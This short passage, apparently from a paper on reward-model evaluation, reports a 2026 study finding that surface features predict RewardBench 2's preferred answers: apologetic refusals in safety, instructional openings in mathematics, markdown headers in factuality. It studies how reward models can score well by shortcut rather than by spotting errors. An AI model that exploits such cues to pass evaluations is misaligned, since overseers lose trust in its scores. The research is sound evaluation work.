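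High benchmark accuracy is weak evidence too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which answer the benchmark counts as better. In the safety section, an apologetic refusal multiplied an answer's odds of being the better one by as much as 161. An instructional opening line predicted the better answer in mathematics, as did markdown headers in factuality. A reward model could score well on these sections by detecting such features, even if it recognised no errors.
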